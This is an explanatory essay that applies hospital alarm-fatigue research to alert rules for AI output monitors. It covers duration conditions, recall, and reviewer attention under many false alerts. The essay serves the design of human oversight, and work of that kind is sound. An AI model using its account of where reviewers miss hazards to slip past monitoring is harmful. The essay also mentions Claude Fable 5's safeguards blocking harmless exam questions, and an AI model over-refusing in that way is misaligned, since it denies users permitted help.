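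Colton, Dinardo and colleagues (2013) reported 316,688 alarms from 6,701 trauma-unit patients in a year. Nearly half (49%) lasted five seconds or less, and 2.4% were classed as "patient crisis". The length of an alarm does not show whether the patient needed help, so the 49% measures how many alarms would be removed by filtering out the short ones, not how many emergencies would be missed.

In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a physician's commentary on the Utah observations, Pierson (2009) suggests that a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once. HaloGuard uses the same kind of "or" rule for text.

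Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues (2017), in *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays*, tested a rule of this kind and counted missed events. They replayed recordings from 25 heart operations, delaying each alarm according to how far the reading was out of range. For heart rate, a mild deviation had to last 60 seconds to trigger an alarm, a serious one 15 seconds and an extreme one six. When a reading improved, the counter tracking this time ran down gradually rather than resetting to zero, so one normal reading did not erase the time already counted.

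The rule cut clinically irrelevant alarms from 3,515 to 931 and missed 13 of 645 relevant events, or 2%. In all 13, the reading returned to normal a few seconds before the delay ended. Schmid and colleagues assume that the anaesthetist, who had heard the undelayed alarm, had already treated the patient. If so, the alarm would still have sounded under the new rule in a real operation, but late. A replay cannot show how much harm the late alarms would have done, and the researchers call for a prospective study.

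### Limits and delays together

A hospital in rural New England uses a much stricter rule on its general wards, and low oxygen has to last longer to trigger more intrusive alerts. The bedside alarm sounds once saturation has been at 80% or less for 15 seconds. If the alarm continues for another 15 seconds, the system pages the patient's nurse, and after a further minute it pages the team.

McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring*, used more than 150,000 hours of recordings to compare a lower oxygen limit and a 15-second delay with settings typical of critical care, where the oxygen limit is 88% and there is no delay. Oxygen and pulse alarms together fell from 83 to 4.2 per 24 hours of monitoring. Lowering the oxygen limit removed 88% of the oxygen alarms, and the delay removed about 71% of the rest. The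 pulse limits were the same in both configurations, so the delay alone removed about 80% of the pulse alarms. A nurse on a 12-hour shift would hear 3.6 minutes of alarms instead of 1.2 hours.

These figures are also counts of alarms, but *Surveillance Monitoring to Improve Patient Safety in Acute Hospital Care Units* (McGrath, Blike and Gale, 2023) reports deaths. Opioid painkillers can slow a patient's breathing fatally, and this happened to 0.02% of patients without continuous monitoring and 0.0009% of patients with it. The difference is based on only four deaths, and the one patient who died in a unit with monitors was not connected to one at the time. The result is encouraging evidence that a strict alarm rule can save lives, but because the study compared strict alarms with no continuous monitoring, it cannot show whether a more sensitive rule would have saved more.

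A delay is more useful for some vital signs than for others. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates how many alarms each change would remove.

| Alarm | Wider limit | Extra ten-second delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen (limit from 90% to 88%) | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure (from 80 to 75 mmHg) | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat (from 40 to 35 beats a minute) | 8% | 55% | 97% |

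The figures are hypothetical maximums, and the paper calls the safety of the new limits debatable. In the last row, the two changes together would remove far more alarms than either alone. A heart rate that stays below 40 for 30 seconds but below 35 for only five seconds would set off an alarm under either change alone, but not under both.

*Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* uses 94,575 hours of monitoring to project alarm rates for many combinations of oxygen saturation limit and alarm delay. With a limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduces the expected alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% with a 20-second delay reduces them more, from 28.8 to 4.8.

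### Slower responses after many alarms

Fewer alarms are useful mainly if people then respond better to the ones that remain. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied this in a children's hospital in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded with no staff in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They then compared this response time with how many of the same child's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

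| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model of 647 alarms. Responses were clearly slower in both higher groups than in the lowest, but the difference between the two higher groups could be due to chance. In the raw ward data, the median response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but the slow responses were much slower. Nurses answered three quarters of the alarms within 18 minutes in the lowest group and within 58 minutes in the highest.

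Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would a heavy workload, and the sample was too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. The nurses may also have been reasoning well. If one child's monitor has sounded 80 times for nothing, the next alarm from that child is probably unimportant too. Acting on that assumption would be sensible on average but would still delay help when an alarm was real.

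Response times depend on more than the number of alarms. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that intensive-care nurses who used a reminder about good alarm practice responded about 15% to 23% faster. A team that reviews AI output could try a similar reminder without changing its alert rule.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can directly vary an alarm's errors, which filming nurses could not do. Psychologists distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, trusting that all is well while it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains the distinction. One would expect false alarms to weaken compliance and misses to weaken reliance.

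Experiments by Dixon and Wickens suggest that false alarms can be worse than misses, a question Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) examine in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. When participants monitored a system using an imperfect alarm, false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses weakened only reliance. People who had stopped trusting the alarm evidently spent more effort checking the system themselves.

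Other experiments, using an aid that was right between 55% and 100% of the time, found more symmetrical effects. False alarms mostly reduced compliance and misses mostly reduced reliance, but each also had a smaller effect on the other measure. Designers therefore cannot assume that reviewers will keep trusting a rule that produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Reviewers who learn of serious misses may start reading unflagged output, leaving less time for the alerts.

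These experiments also provide evidence about how reliable an alarm must be to help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep relying on an aid even when its reliability is below about 75%. That figure does not transfer to AI monitors, because such experiments usually measure reliability as the share of all judgements that are correct, and failures are common in the laboratory. When hazards are very rare, a monitor can be right 99% of the time even though nearly all its alerts are false.

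If a rule flags a share R of the hazards and reviewers act correctly on a share a of the real alerts, the rule and reviewers together catch R × a of the hazards. Requiring ten harmful tokens instead of one lowered the Streaming Content Monitor's recall from 99% to 91%. If reviewers acted correctly on 80% of real alerts under the looser rule, they would have to do so on more than 87% under the stricter rule for it to catch more hazards overall. An improvement of that size is plausible with only a tenth as many false alarms, although nurses' response times are weak evidence of how much people who read text would improve.

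In an extreme pattern called probability matching, people respond to alarms only about as often as they expect them to be real. If one response in 100 is hazardous, about 6% of the monitor's alerts would be correct under the looser rule and 38% under the stricter one. Reviewers who opened those shares of alerts at random would catch 6% of the hazards under the looser rule and 35% under the stricter one, so the stricter rule would catch far more despite its lower recall. Reviewers who have to open every alert cannot skip any, but they can still read each one less carefully.

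### False alerts and true alerts that need no action

An alert can be correct but require no action. For example, a monitor might accurately report that a child's heart rate is above the alarm limit when the child is only crying. Bonafide and colleagues therefore avoid the word "false". They call an alarm valid if it correctly describes the patient's state, and actionable if it is valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. The table classifies 2,445 alarms about patients' vital signs and heart rhythms this way.

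| Unit | Invalid | Valid, but no action needed | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.4% | 62.7% | 12.9% |
| General ward | 61.1% | 37.9% | 1.0% |

Filtering out every invalid alarm would still leave nurses with mostly unactionable ones. The actionable share would rise from 12.9% to 17% in intensive care and from 1.0% to 2.6% on the ward. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care are the clearest example, since 95% were valid but only 1% were actionable. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (Schondelmeyer, Daraiseh and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of alarms on general wards at up to 152 per child per day.

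A duration condition removes an invalid alarm if its cause is brief, such as a movement that disturbs a sensor. It removes a valid but unactionable alarm only if the patient's condition is also brief, and many such conditions last. For example, a patient with chronic lung disease may have low oxygen all day, which the staff already know.

Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016), in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, simulated oxygen alarms on 962 patient records and found that a stricter rule left alarms that were more likely to reflect a lasting drop in oxygen but came mostly from a few patients. With a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay, oxygen levels recovered within a minute in 71% of alarms. With a limit of 84% and a 45-second delay, they did so in only 8.5%. Under the stricter rule, the tenth of records with the highest alarm rates accounted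 for 82% of the total alarm rate, up from 57%. Lansdowne and colleagues suggest individual settings for such patients, which staff would have to adjust during the stay because few patients had high alarm rates throughout.

The adaptive delay that Schmid and colleagues tested removed almost three quarters of the irrelevant alarms, but 54% of the remaining alarms were still irrelevant. Much longer delays do not guarantee a better result. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors, describes a system that raised an alert only after a reading had been out of range for at least 14 minutes. Two reviewers judged 33 of its 94 alerts about patients' vital signs true and 41 false, and could not decide about the other 20. The system also sent 878 alerts about technical problems, which no condition on the patient's readings would have reduced.

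Engineers who run cloud services have the same trouble with alerts that persist. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Some raised tens of thousands a day when nothing had failed. The company's rules can already require a condition to persist before raising an alert, but many useless alerts stayed on whether or not anything was wrong, typically because someone had set a threshold too low. Others came back every night when a machine restarted on schedule.

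A duration condition requires a signal to persist before it triggers an alert, but their filter treats persistent alerts as probable noise, because an alert that is nearly always on provides little new information. To find these alerts, it adds an artificial alert that fires every minute and looks for real alerts that often coincide with it. The filter cut the number of alerts by 94% to 96% on four test systems. The company also tried to repair the rules themselves, using language models to propose changes to 1,174 of them, and its engineers accepted 375. The lower alert count alone doesn't show that the filter kept every important alert, since a fault that had gone unrepaired for weeks could look just like noise.

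People who review conversations with AI also get both false alarms and correct alerts that need no action. In the tests of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, psychologists found no risk in 77% of the 344 flagged conversations they read. In nearly all the rest, the chatbot had already offered crisis resources, though some of those users may still have needed more help. These figures do not measure whether the psychologists became less attentive as they read.

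Requiring a high score to last longer before it triggers an alert would rarely prevent alerts where the chatbot has already offered help, because the score correctly stays high when a user talks about suicide for many turns. To reduce these alerts, an operator could add a rule that lowers an alert's priority when the chatbot has made a suitable offer of help. The operator could also merge all alerts on one conversation and reopen a reviewed case only if the score rises or a new kind of risk appears. With either change, reviewers could miss a user whose situation gets worse while the score stays the same.

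Sending each alert to fewer people helps with both kinds. McGrath and colleagues calculated that, even with the strict settings, a nurse on a 25-bed unit would hear 25 alarms per shift if every alarm sounded across the unit, but 10 if alarms were audible only near the patients concerned. The nurse would receive only two pages.

### When many false alarms are acceptable

Alarm fatigue matters only where a person has to respond. When an alert automatically blocks a reply, repeated alerts don't tire reviewers or make the blocking less reliable, so an operator setting a duration condition for automatic blocking doesn't need to account for reviewers' attention. False alarms affect users instead, as when Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless exam questions. People who are often blocked for no reason may reword harmless requests until they pass, which makes their behaviour harder to tell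 from an attacker's.

Some hazards are also serious enough to justify reading many false alerts. In the earlier example with one hazardous conversation in 10,000, reviewers read about 132 alerts, or 4.4 hours' work, for each hazard they found, which is a small effort if the hazard is a conversation about building a biological weapon.

This many false alerts is acceptable only if reviewers still recognise the one real case among the 132. The general ward in the children's hospital had a similar proportion, with one actionable alarm in 100, and responses there were slow. But those nurses were also caring for other patients, while a dedicated reviewer has no such competing work. An operator can help by putting alerts on catastrophic hazards in a separate queue, with a sensitive rule and a small team. The operator can also apply a stricter duration condition to minor hazards, so that alerts on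 them don't crowd out the catastrophic ones.

An operator can use planted test cases to measure whether reviewers stay alert. If they act on 48 of 50 planted cases in quiet weeks but only 40 of 50 in busy ones, the volume of alerts is probably causing them to miss real hazards too. The operator can then compare that loss with the recall that would be lost under a stricter rule.
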